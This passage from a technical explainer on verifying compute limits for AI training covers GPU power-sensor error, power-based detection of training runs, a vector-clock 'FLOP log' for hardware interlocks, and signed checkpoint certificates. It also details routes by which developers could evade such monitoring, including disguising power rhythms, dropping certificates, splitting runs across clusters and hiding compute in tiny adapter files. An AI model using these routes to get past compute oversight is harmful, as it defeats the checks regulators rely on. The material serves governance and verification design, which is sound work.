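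A regulator who receives honest figures and wants to catch mistakes can use the average error. A treaty between rivals would need a figure closer to the bound, though perhaps not the most extreme case, because developers want to train useful models and some ways of distorting a meter's estimate waste most of the chip's time. How much this lowers the bound is still an open question, but the two transformer blocks suggest it could be a lot.

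### The accuracy of power sensors

The bound assumes a nearly perfect meter, but the sensors built into GPUs have errors. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and compared some of them with an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave an accuracy of 5 watts, but in most cases the error was within about 5% of the reading, which is up to 35 watts for a chip that draws 700.

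The error differed between chips, but on any one chip the reading rose almost perfectly in line with the true power. An inspector could therefore correct a chip's sensor by testing it once against a good meter. Across thousands of chips the errors might cancel out, though Yang and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed.

The sensors also measure power only part of the time. Yang and colleagues found that the sensor on the A100 and the H100 averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, and the sensor on the V100 over 10 of every 20. This causes little error if the power is steady or if its changes fall at random relative to the sampling. But when an A100 alternated between high and low power about every 100 milliseconds, the error in the measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Repeating the work with short, controlled delays reduced that to less than 5%.

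In the 2023 study's test cases, better measurement practice reduced the gap between the energy figures and the external meter's readings by 35 percentage points on average, and by as much as 65. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) still cites the measurement problem as a reason not to take readings from these chips at face value. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that even Nvidia's newer "instantaneous" readings update only about ten times per second.

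Many researchers still rely on the built-in sensors. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), a study for planning data centres, accepts an error of 5% in Nvidia's power readings. That is reasonable for deciding how much electricity a building needs, but small errors can matter more for a compute limit. If an A100 draws 300 watts, 5% is 15 watts, which the most energy-efficient hidden work in the bound could use to perform almost a tenth of a machine's operations. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's total-energy counter, so Kimpson and colleagues took the 5% from its documentation for much older GPUs.

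### Power as a check on other readings

Petrie and Aarne suggest using power to cross-check other measurements of an accelerator, and consider power readings difficult to falsify without physical modifications. A developer who tampered with the performance counters would then also have to make the power readings match. This protection is weaker if the sensor is outside the enclosure, where an owner can alter it much more easily.

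Power measurements would expose large discrepancies better than small ones. In the A100 experiments, no idle state drew more than 96.2 watts, so if the counters showed an idle chip while it drew 300 watts, something would clearly be wrong. But a counter that missed a third of the operations could still be consistent with the measured power, because the values in the matrices can change the energy used per operation by almost a factor of two.

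Changes in power over time can also help to identify the type of work. In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of power-based training detection. Two later studies give some figures. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the regular rhythm in power use that appears when many chips complete each training step together. Its method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated readings from a whole facility, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

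Only one of eight simulated ways of disguising the rhythm worked. Its strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93–267% more compute to train a model to the same standard.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used measurements from a coil that senses the current supplied to a GPU. The 23.4 hours of recordings covered idle periods, inference and training. A program learned what idle periods and inference looked like, and was then tested on the training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. The method relies on good examples of the permitted work. When the examples left out idle periods, for instance, the program raised false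 alarms during almost all idle periods.

Neither method counts operations, but they could help a verifier set an upper limit on the number. A verifier who knew which chips were training, and for how long, could multiply that time by the chips' peak speed.

### Reading power inside the enclosure

A trusted component inside the enclosure could read the chip's power, its clock speed, and the number format of everything the chip runs. The formula gives some idea of how much this would help, but that estimate is inferred from the bound. Nobody has built such a component and measured how much it helps.

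If the component could confirm that the chip ran only 16-bit work, hidden operations would each use at least 0.76 picojoules and would have no speed advantage, so γ would be 1. Knowing the clock speed would reveal the voltage, which the verifier needs to repeat the declared work under the same conditions. With the same assumed difference of 0.05 picojoules, s would be 0.05 ÷ 0.76, or 0.066. If the component also reported the overhead directly, the remaining uncertainty would be about 8.5 watts, and b would be 8.5 ÷ (0.76 × 312), or 0.036.

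The bound would then be about 0.1 machines, compared with 1.16 for a meter that has only the format of the declared work. It would be highest when declared work took up about 90% of the chip's capacity, so the true total could be roughly 10% above the declared one. The bound doesn't assume that the hidden work is useful, but the verifier would have to repeat the declared work and closely match its energy use.

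A component with reliable access to the format and clock speed could probably also read the chip's activity counters. It could then count operations more directly and use power to detect when that count was badly wrong.

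## Combining counts across accelerators

Even if every accelerator keeps a good local count, a verifier still needs a way to combine the counts. Petrie and Aarne propose merging them whenever accelerators exchange data, using a rule that a reader can work through by hand.

### Why a single total fails

Operations can be counted twice if each interlock keeps one running total, sends it with outgoing data, and adds any total that arrives with incoming data. Petrie and Aarne give an example. Accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, along with its total. B performs 1,000 more, which brings its total to 3,000, and sends its result and total back to A. A adds the 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place, because it has counted its own 2,000 twice.

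The error compounds with each message. If A and B keep passing the data back and forth without doing any more arithmetic, the totals rise to 8,000, then 13,000, then 21,000. After a hundred more messages, the total would exceed 10²⁴, the ceiling in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, even though the accelerators had done only 3,000 operations. Copies of a model exchange parameter changes at every training step, so a running total would be useless almost immediately.

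Another approach is to keep the larger of the two totals instead of adding them, and continue counting from there. This gives the right answer for A and B, but it fails when accelerators work in parallel. If each performs 1,000 operations separately and B then sends its result to A, A's total stays at 1,000, although the true figure is 2,000. In the Llama-sized example, where 16,000 chips work in parallel, the total would be about one chip's share, or 2.3 × 10²¹ instead of 3.6 × 10²⁵.

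### The merge rule

Petrie and Aarne avoid both errors by giving each source its own entry. Every interlock keeps a FLOP log, a table of the sources whose work could have reached its accelerator, with a count for each. The procedure is:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it back on.
2. The interlock generates a new session ID and sets the count for that session to zero. It raises this count as the accelerator works.
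3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock puts its entire FLOP log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock reads the log. It adds any sources it doesn't already have, and for every other source it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The total for a piece of data is the sum of all the entries in its log.

In the example with two accelerators, A sends the log "A: 2,000", and B sends back "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". A's own entry already matches, so A adds only the entry for B to its log. The entries sum to 3,000.

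Turning the accelerator off prevents an undercount, because a log that starts at zero would leave out the operations behind any earlier results still in memory. The new ID prevents a second kind of undercount. Suppose an accelerator performed 5,000 operations, restarted its count under the same ID and performed 3,000 more. Other interlocks would compare 3,000 with the 5,000 they already had, keep the 5,000 and miss the new work. With a new ID, the two sessions have separate entries that add up to 8,000.

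A longer example shows how the logs of three accelerators can differ. Each log in the table lists the counts for A, B and C, in that order.

| Event | A's log | B's log | C's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A performs 400 operations | 400, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2. A sends data to B | 400, 0, 0 | 400, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3. B performs 300 operations | 400, 0, 0 | 400, 300, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4. C performs 200 operations | 400, 0, 0 | 400, 300, 0 | 0, 0, 200 |
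| 5. B sends data to C | 400, 0, 0 | 400, 300, 0 | 400, 300, 200 |
| 6. A performs 100 more operations | 500, 0, 0 | 400, 300, 0 | 400, 300, 200 |
| 7. C sends data to A | 500, 300, 200 | 400, 300, 0 | 400, 300, 200 |
| 8. B performs 50 more operations | 500, 300, 200 | 400, 350, 0 | 400, 300, 200 |
| 9. A sends data to B | 500, 300, 200 | 500, 350, 200 | 400, 300, 200 |

When C's data reaches A, the log that comes with it has an out-of-date count of 400 operations for A. A has done another 100 since then, so A keeps its own count of 500.

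By the end, the accelerators have performed a total of 1,050 operations, but only B's log adds up to that. A's log adds up to 1,000, because B's last 50 operations never reached A, and C's adds up to 900. All three totals are right, since each covers only the operations that could have influenced the data on that accelerator. If each accelerator had kept only a single running total, the same messages would have left B with 2,150.

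### Why the higher count is the right one

An accelerator's count only goes up during a session, so the entry "A: 500" stands for the first 500 operations that A performed. If an interlock has 400 for A and receives 500, adding the two would count the first 400 operations twice.

Schwarz and Mattern (1994) set out the general argument in *Detecting causal relationships in distributed computations*. They start with an impractical method in which each process keeps a complete list of the events that could have affected it and sends the whole list with every message. For a large training run, the list would have about 10²⁵ entries. But the listed events from any one process always form an unbroken series starting with its first event, so the list only needs to hold the number of the latest event from each process. Merging two lists then means taking the larger number for each process.

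If the local counts are right and the interlocks work properly, the rule counts every operation that reached the data through a chain of messages. Suppose an operation on A affected a result on C by way of B. A's count already included that operation when A sent its data to B, so B received an entry for A that was at least that high. B never lowers an entry, so the log it later sent to C had an entry for A that was at least that high too. The same argument applies to a chain of any length. The log also never includes work that had no route to the data, because C can only receive an entry for A with data that came from A, directly or through others.

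Schwarz and Mattern assume that each process does one thing at a time, but accelerators don't. If an accelerator runs two jobs at once, the log for either job's output will include the operations of both, so the error is always an overcount.

Petrie and Aarne mention that the rule may miss work towards messages that are never sent. Suppose 100 accelerators each attempt a maths problem to produce training text, and only the successful one sends its solution. The log would include that accelerator's operations but not those of the other 99. If one accelerator had made all 100 attempts in turn, the log would include the operations for all of them. The failed attempts didn't affect the wording of the successful one, but the developer had to pay for them to get it.

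### Clocks that count events

Computer scientists had worked out most of this decades earlier to order events on machines that have no common clock. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines one event as having "happened before" another if both took place on the same machine and it came first, if it was the sending of a message and the other was the receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects the two. This means that the earlier event could have causally affected the later one. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, even if a wall clock would put one earlier.

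The causal past of a piece of data is everything that happened before it in Lamport's sense. Lamport compared his definition to special relativity, where the order of events depends on the signals that could travel between them, but he considered only the messages that machines actually send. Petrie and Aarne follow the same convention, so their count excludes the 99 failed attempts.

Lamport also described a simple clock in which each machine keeps one number, raises it between events, and, when a message arrives, moves it past the number sent with it. An event that could have affected another always has the lower number, but the converse doesn't always hold. This is essentially the method of keeping the larger total, and it fails as an operation count because it ignores work done in parallel.

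Vector clocks fix this by keeping one number for each process. *Efficient Timestamps for Capturing Causality* (2016) credits them to Friedemann Mattern and Colin Fidge, though Schwarz and Mattern say that several people invented them independently and that database researchers had used similar vectors in the early 1980s. Each process raises its own entry by one for every event and, when a message arrives, sets each entry to the higher of its own value and the message's. A FLOP log is a vector clock in which every floating-point operation counts as an event, though in practice the interlock would raise the count by billions at a time. Schwarz and Mattern also describe a version for a changing set of processes, which stores pairs of process and count and leaves out the zeros, as a FLOP log does.

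Some databases use the same structure, called a grow-only counter, which is a type of conflict-free replicated data type. A website with three data centres might use one to count its visitors. Each data centre raises its own entry, keeps the highest value it has received for each of the other two, and adds up all three when it needs a total. Merging the same log twice changes nothing, and the order in which logs arrive doesn't matter, so a repeated or delayed message can't corrupt the count.

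### What a shorter log would lose

A log with an entry for every accelerator gets long in a large cluster, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise groups of counts where the network's layout allows it. This kind of shortening has a known limit. According to *Efficient Timestamps for Capturing Causality*, Bernadette Charron-Bost showed that some patterns of communication require a vector clock with as many entries as there are processes.

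Charron-Bost's result concerns the order of events, but an exact FLOP total requires just as much information if any log might later merge with any other. Suppose two logs each total 1,000, one containing only "A: 1,000" and the other only "B: 1,000". Merging each with a third log that contains only "A: 1,000" leaves the first total at 1,000 but raises the second to 2,000. A device that had stored only the total could not determine the correct merged total. The same is true of any two different logs, because merging each with some third log would produce different totals.

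Group summaries have this problem too. Suppose A and B form a group, and each performs 1,000 operations. A receiver gets one summary that covers only A's work and another that covers only B's, and both read "group: 1,000". If the receiver keeps the higher number, it records 1,000 operations instead of 2,000. If it adds them, it gets the correct total here, but it would count A's work twice if both summaries had covered A.

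A summary is safe if all the group's output passes through one node that counts all the members' work, whether or not it contributed to the message. Each summary then includes all the earlier ones, so keeping the highest is enough. The total may overstate the work behind a message but can't understate it. The node must still pass on entries for sources outside the group separately. If it added them to the group's figure, a source could get its own work back in that figure and count it twice, as in the running-total example.

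The sealed rack of 72 accelerators with a single shared count is already a summary of this type. With racks of that size, a million accelerators would need about 14,000 entries.

In some networks, a summary is enough for an exact count. If the accelerators form a tree, with exactly one route between any two, each needs only one number per neighbour, the amount of work that has reached it from that neighbour's side. When it sends data to a neighbour, it also sends the sum of its own work and the numbers for its other neighbours. Work can't come back by another route, so it is never counted twice.

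*Partially Replicated Causally Consistent Shared Memory* (2017) finds a similar saving for databases in which each machine stores only part of the data. The minimum record a machine needs to keep updates in order depends on its number of neighbours when shared data links the machines in a tree, but on the total number of machines when they all store everything. With 1,000 machines and up to a trillion updates from each, a machine with three neighbours in a tree would need at least 240 bits, compared with about 40,000 if every machine stored everything.

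Training clusters rarely allow this saving, because they usually have several routes between chips, and a saved file can carry results between parts of a cluster without using any of those routes.

*Efficient Timestamps for Capturing Causality* also mentions clocks of constant size, which give up some accuracy about the order of events. An operation count could likewise give up some accuracy to stay a constant size, provided that it never undercounted.

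### No test so far

Nobody appears to have published a test of the merge rule on accelerators, or of any of the engineering around it. The theory is well established, but the speeds and costs below are calculated rather than measured.

Petrie and Aarne report no experiment. They leave checking the number of FLOPs behind an output to future work, but say it should be fairly easy once there is a trustworthy record of the computation. They estimate that basic checks of this kind would take four person-years, and developers could begin with software on any computer. Ansari says the flexHEG design prevents double counting, but considers hardware operation counting the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals.

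Related work on network traffic is at a similar stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that record digests of everything entering or leaving a cluster. It argues that a quick demonstration with one server or rack for each side could represent a large deployment almost fully. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems, one of which is making such binding records on the network data path.

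A small demonstration could work for the merge rule too. The difficulty at full scale is the length of the log, which researchers with three servers could imitate by adding a million dummy entries.

### The cost of sending the log

Petrie and Aarne allow 28 bytes per accelerator, with 16 for the session ID and 12 for the count. Twelve bytes can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10²⁸. Eight bytes, a common size for large integers, would run out after about 13 hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. One more bit shows whether a source is an accelerator or external data. External data needs a 32-byte digest instead of a session ID and count.

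A log for a million accelerators takes up 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. Unlike a record of every kernel, the log doesn't grow as the run continues, only when new sources join.

Over a link that carries 100 gigabytes per second, 30 megabytes takes 0.3 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. They are right about large transfers, but the log has to travel with small ones too. The transformer layer from the kernel-counting example gives some idea of the sizes, if each of its numbers takes 2 bytes:

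| Data in the message | Size | Added by a log of 16,000 sources (448 KB) | Added by a log of 1 million sources (28 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large block of parameter changes | 1 GB | 0.04% | 2.8% |
| The layer's output for 4,096 tokens | 33.6 MB | 1.3% | 83% |
| 512 tokens on their way to one expert | 4.2 MB | 11% | 6.7 times the data |
| A single token | 8 KB | 55 times the data | 3,400 times the data |

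The log adds little traffic in a cluster the size of Meta's unless the messages are very short. With a million separate sources, it nearly doubles the traffic even when an accelerator passes on the output of a whole layer.

Enclosing whole racks would greatly reduce the logging needed. The smallest and most frequent messages tend to travel over the fast links inside a rack, and they need no log if the rack has a single count. The logs of messages between racks would also have 1/72 as many entries.

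The interlock has to process the logs as well as send them. If it received 1,000 messages per second, each with a million entries, it would have to make a billion comparisons per second and match up the session IDs each time, which is a heavy load for a small, auditable processor.

Each interlock could keep a record of what it has sent to each recipient and send only the entries that have changed. Almost every accelerator works continuously during training, so almost every entry changes from one training step to the next. Within a step, however, two accelerators may exchange many messages while few of the entries they hold change. An interlock would therefore only have to send a full set of counts about once per step.

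It could also make that set smaller. If the interlocks agreed on a numbered list of sources beforehand, they could leave out the IDs and send only the increase in each count. In a ten-second step, an accelerator running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, so its entry would take 7 bytes instead of 28.

The disadvantage is that a lost message would leave the count too low from then on, because later messages wouldn't fill the gap. The interlocks would have to confirm that each update had arrived, and go back to the full log if one went missing. With full logs, a lost message does no harm, because the data it carried is lost too.

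### Data that leaves while the chip is working

An accelerator can keep calculating while its output is being sent. The interlock sends the log before the output, so operations performed after the log is sent could affect the end of the output without appearing in the log.

Petrie and Aarne solve this by adding a fixed allowance to the local count. Sending 1 gigabyte at 100 gigabytes per second takes 10 milliseconds, during which an H100 at its peak 16-bit speed could perform about 10¹³ operations. If the accelerator had performed 5 × 10¹⁸ operations so far, the log would record 5 × 10¹⁸ plus 10¹³. If the true count passed that figure before the transfer finished, the interlock would stop the transfer.

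The allowance doesn't build up over a run, because each new log from an accelerator replaces the earlier entry instead of adding to it. The new log has a higher true count plus the same allowance. With 16,000 accelerators, the total excess would be 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than one part in 100 million of the Llama-sized run.

Incoming data is harder to handle. If new data reached the accelerator halfway through a transfer, it could influence the rest of the output, and the log already sent would not show where that data came from. Petrie and Aarne propose holding incoming data in the interlock until the transfer finishes. At 100 gigabytes per second, 10 milliseconds of incoming data is 1 gigabyte, but their requirements for the network card mention only a buffer large enough to read a small fraction of the passing data. Holding data back would also slow training, because developers such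 as Meta and DeepSeek try to overlap communication with calculation.

Splitting the output into smaller pieces would shorten the wait. With 10-megabyte pieces, the interlock would only have to hold each one for a tenth of a millisecond. But every piece needs an up-to-date log, which for 16,000 sources would add 4.5% to the traffic.

A larger allowance could reduce the traffic, although Petrie and Aarne use it only for streaming. Each interlock could report a count that its accelerator won't reach for another hour, and block all output if the accelerator reached that count before the next report. Each entry would then change once an hour instead of constantly, so interlocks that send only changes would send very little. Over a 66-day run, this would overstate the total by about 0.06%. Short runs would need a smaller allowance, because 16,000 chips perform 2.3 × 10²² operations in an hour,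 enough to take a small run past the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring.

### Switches and broken machines

The same merge rule applies to trusted switches that add up numbers in transit. A switch takes the logs that arrive with its inputs, keeps the highest count for each source and attaches the merged log to the sum.

The switch could log its own arithmetic, but the entry would be small. Adding a billion numbers from each of 64 accelerators takes 63 billion additions, about as many operations as one H100 performs in a sixth of a millisecond. Leaving out one of the incoming logs would matter far more, because every accelerator that received the sum would have too low a total.

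This scheme handles breakdowns better than one in which every device has to report at the end. If an accelerator fails, its last known count stays in the other logs. Any work it did after its last message never reached another device, so the count is correct without it. But if an accelerator's interlock fails and loses its log, the data on that accelerator no longer has a recorded history, and the safe response is to erase the data and restart from a saved copy.

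Each time an accelerator loses power, it gets a new session ID and adds an entry to the log. If operators had turned off one server with eight accelerators at each of Meta's 466 interruptions, the log would have gained fewer than 4,000 entries. If they had turned off all 16,000 accelerators each time, it would have gained about 7.5 million, or 209 megabytes. Restarting only the software wouldn't add any entries, because the session would continue.

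The type of restart also affects whether the total includes discarded work. After a failure, the cluster goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the work it had done since then. If it lost ten minutes of work each time, 466 interruptions would waste about 78 hours, or 6% of Meta's 54 days. If the accelerators stayed on, their counts would include the discarded work, since the interlock can't rule out that some of its results survived in memory. If they lost power, the discarded work couldn't affect the final model and would drop out of the total.

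### Certificates for saved weights

A checkpoint may sit in storage for months before anyone uses it again, so its history has to be stored with it. Petrie and Aarne propose that data leaving the system carry a signed certificate with the detailed FLOP log. The signature should also cover a digest of the file, to prevent an owner from attaching an old certificate to newer weights.

An interlock that loads the checkpoint would verify the signature and the digest, then merge the log as it would one from another accelerator. In the earlier example of five supposedly unrelated runs, the second run would start with 9 × 10²³ operations already in its log and pass the 10²⁴ ceiling about a ninth of the way through.

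The certificate needs the full log because totals alone aren't enough to count the operations behind a model made by combining two others. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10²³ FLOPs, makes two copies, trains each on different text with another 10²³ FLOPs, and then averages their parameters. Each copy has a total of 5 × 10²³. Adding these gives 10²⁴, which counts the base model twice. With detailed logs, the entries for the base model match, so they can be counted once, giving the correct total of 6 × 10²³.

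Clusters often save a checkpoint in many pieces. If each of 16,000 accelerators saved its own piece with its own log, the logs would take up about 7 gigabytes, compared with 810 gigabytes for the parameters of the Llama-sized model at 2 bytes each. For a million accelerators, separate logs would take up 28 terabytes, so it would be better for the interlocks to merge their logs first and sign one certificate covering all the pieces.

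A verifier could tell from a detailed log roughly how many accelerators took part and how much work each did, which a developer may not want to disclose. Petrie and colleagues intend to keep these details from the verifier. The detailed certificate could stay encrypted for use by other interlocks, while a guarantee processor adds up the entries and signs a separate statement that the total is below the limit.

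Certificates also have to remain checkable after the device that signed them is retired, so somebody must keep its public key. If an inspector later finds that a device was tampered with, the detailed logs could help identify the affected models, provided there is a record of which device used which session ID. But this only works for models whose logs still include that device, and a compromised interlock could have left itself out of them.

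An owner could also load the weights without their certificate. The interlock would then receive a file with no FLOP log, and the merge rule would not distinguish it from a batch of new training text.

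## Data that enters from outside

If a developer loaded each saved model without its certificate, the five supposedly unrelated runs would again pass as separate. The final model's log would show only a fifth of the true count, even though every interlock had worked as designed. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". It can also happen through parameter changes from a second cluster or text written by another model, since both can contain the results of uncounted work. Petrie and colleagues still list the problem as open.

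Nearly all data that enters from outside is legitimate. The Llama-sized example uses 60 terabytes of training text, at about 4 bytes per token, and much of it comes from the web. Developers also buy data, and users type prompts. Some legitimate files took a great deal of computation to produce. A developer might download an open model such as DeepSeek V3, and every model that already existed when the system came into use would lack a log. If the developer declares what such a file is, the verifier can add an entry for the estimated training compute.

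A problem arises when a developer presents the product of hidden work as ordinary data. The developer may have done that work on chips with no trusted component. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for the data or the system could delay it, with an exemption for small amounts.

### Hashing the data and auditing it later

When external data arrives, the interlock calculates the data's digest and adds an entry to the FLOP log with the digest and the amount of data. The entry then travels with everything the data could have influenced, just as the operation counts do. If the 60 terabytes arrived in 1-gigabyte files, their digests would take up about 1.9 megabytes.

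Later, an auditor inspects the same files and signs a statement listing their digests. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the auditor could trace random portions of the files to their sources to confirm that people produced them. The verifier then looks for any digest in the log that no auditor has signed. Changing a single character in a file would change its digest, so the developer can't show the auditor one file and train on another. But the digest only identifies the file, so the verifier relies on the auditor's judgement for everything else about it.

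Random checks work well against large hidden files. The weights of the Llama-sized model take up 810 gigabytes, or 1.35% of the training data, and don't look like readable text. An auditor who checked 340 random passages would have a 99% chance of finding part of them. For a 6-megabyte file, the auditor would need to check about 46 million passages to have the same chance. A program could scan all 60 terabytes for unreadable content, which would help find small files of numbers but not machine-written prose.

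Developers may not want anyone to inspect their data. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that showing it to auditors is not necessarily private, though they think somebody could develop a private method. Audited public datasets would reduce the auditing needed, because one inspection would serve every developer who used them. Until the audit is finished, a certificate can account only for the operations in the log, not for the files from outside.

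### Making the data wait

Another remedy is to check only that the data is old enough, which doesn't require anyone to read it. An auditor could attest that they saw the data's digest a certain time ago, or the developer could have put the digest on a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to rewrite. The count would still leave out any hidden work that went into the data, so the delay only limits how fast a developer can build on that work.

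Petrie and Aarne give an example in which the devices halt any workload at 10²⁶ FLOPs and outside data has to be three months old. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ by restarting from saved checkpoints would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The correct figures are nine restarts and 27 months, because the first of the ten segments isn't a restart and doesn't have to wait.

The 27 months are waiting time alone. If each segment takes t months to run, the whole sequence takes 10t + 27 months. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, the effect depends heavily on the size of the cluster:

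| Chips | One segment | Ten segments without waiting | Ten segments with waiting | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 5.9 months | 59 months | 86 months | 1.5 times |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 37 months | 3.8 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 28 months | 29 times |

The delay therefore works best against developers who could otherwise pass the limit fastest. It does much less to prevent a modest excess, since doubling the limit takes only one restart and three months. The chips can also do other work in the meantime, so the rule slows each model without reducing the total amount of training.

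Honest developers would have to train on data at least three months old. That seems tolerable for most web text but awkward for news or for correcting faults users have just reported. A combined rule could let audited data in immediately and delay the rest.

### A delay of a few seconds

A developer could also split one large run between two clusters, each staying under the limit and treating the other's results as external data. Delaying external data by three months would prevent this, but Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds might slow the run enough to matter. The interlock could impose the delay by holding incoming data in a buffer.

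The more often the clusters exchange results, the more the delay slows training. Adding a five-second wait to every ten-second training step would make the run 50% longer. If the clusters exchanged results only once every 1,000 seconds, the same wait would make it 0.5% longer.

The buffer's size depends on the speed of the outside connection. At 100 gigabytes per second, five seconds of data would fill 500 gigabytes, far too much for a network card. But reading 60 terabytes over 66 days requires only about 10.5 megabytes per second for the entire cluster, so five seconds of data would fill about 53 megabytes.

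Limiting the connection to that speed would probably do more than the delay. A full set of parameter changes for the Llama-sized model, at 2 bytes each, would take about 21 hours to arrive. The limit is much less of an obstacle if the useful result of a computation fits in a small file.

### How much computation a byte can carry

Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation or a significant delay, as long as the log recorded the amounts so that they couldn't build up. They don't say how small the amounts should be. A safe limit depends on how much computation could have gone into producing each byte.

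Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), and storing its full weights at 2 bytes per parameter takes 2N bytes. Each byte therefore represents about 3D FLOPs, which depends on the amount of training text but not on the size of the model. With 15 trillion tokens, this is about 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOPs per byte.

Changes to an existing model can be far smaller than the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrices and, for each one, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The thin matrices form an adapter, which a developer can store and send separately. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the size of the smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as 3 million parameters. That is about 6 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

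These adapters worked as well as full training when the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. The proposed explanation is that the model learns only about one bit from each attempt, which is whether it succeeded. The model made about 320,000 attempts in the company's run on a set of maths problems, so it had at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, to learn. In ordinary training on text, nearly every token carries some information, and adapters did worse than full training when the dataset was too large for them.

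The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information a model gains from two kinds of training. Learning from text gives it roughly 3 bits per token for most of the run, while reinforcement learning gives less than one bit per 10,000-token attempt. For the hardest tasks, where an attempt might take a million tokens, each FLOP may yield only about a millionth as much information as in learning from text. The article treats this as a problem for developers, who get little for their compute, but it also matters to a verifier because the product of an enormous amount of compute might fit into a tiny file.

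DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, which by this reckoning provided about 660 kilobytes of information. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, and each token took 8 operations for each of the 37 billion parameters in use (2 to generate it and 6 to learn from it), the training would have used 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ per byte of information. That is about 500 times the figure for full weights.

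This limit comes from information theory. A file of rewards would not by itself save much work, because a developer would have to regenerate the attempts and repeat the training to turn the rewards back into a trained model. The Oxford article also warns that a model may not absorb everything available, and that rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit. For an allowance, it matters most whether somebody can store the finished improvement in a small file that works immediately.

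### Improvements that fit in 26 bytes

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed that a few bytes of new data can improve a model, at least at maths. Its method, TinyLoRA, trains a handful of numbers that all of the model's matrices can share. Fixed random matrices convert those numbers into a change for each matrix, so only the numbers need storing. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%.

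The training covered 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each, or 90,000 attempts in total. If every attempt had reached the maximum length of 4,096 tokens, the run would have taken about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 8.6 × 10¹⁷ per byte. School maths problems don't need such long answers, so the real figures might be a tenth of these or less. Even a hundredth would be nearly 200 times the FLOPs per byte for full weights.

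The size of the improvement is uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K, a result taken from another study, and 91.8% after training 13 parameters on a harder set of problems. That is a gain of under four points instead of 15. But the same table shows larger gains on harder material. The average score across six maths tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters trained, to 53.2 with 196, and to 55.2 with all of them.

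Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer answers. Qwen models' earlier training may also have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well. Supervised training, in which the model copies worked answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. These results suggest that a tiny file can bring out an ability that earlier training created, but can't replace that training.

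Morris and colleagues warned that their results might not extend beyond maths. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, have since found something similar in programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. They first trained a model with an ordinary adapter, then taught a second model with a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it, and finally rounded the adapter's numbers to save space. The results were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the original adapters and kept 84–97% of the accuracy. (That is a share of the total accuracy, including what the model could do before training, so the share of the improvement that survived may be lower.)

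Some small adapters take little compute to train. *Tina* used reinforcement learning to train adapters on a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting models matched or beat other reasoning models built on the same base, with a tiny fraction of the compute. An improvement that takes so little compute hardly affects a compute limit, whether or not anyone counts it.

### What a distillation set carries

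Developers can also transfer an ability as text. In distillation, a student model trains on answers written by a teacher model. Morris and colleagues cite a finding that a thousand examples can be enough to teach reasoning. At 10,000 tokens each, those examples would total about 40 megabytes. If the teacher used 37 billion parameters per token, writing them would take 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per byte.

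But the causal past of the text also includes the teacher's training. For DeepSeek-R1, that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which raises the figure to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per byte. A single sentence from the model would have the same 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs behind it, though the student wouldn't benefit from all that work. The causal past puts an upper limit on what the student could have gained, and the limit is extremely loose for text from a large model.

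Suppose the verifier wants unexplained data to hide no more than 10²² FLOPs, which is 1% of the ceiling in the treaty draft. The table shows the allowance that each kind of data would permit:

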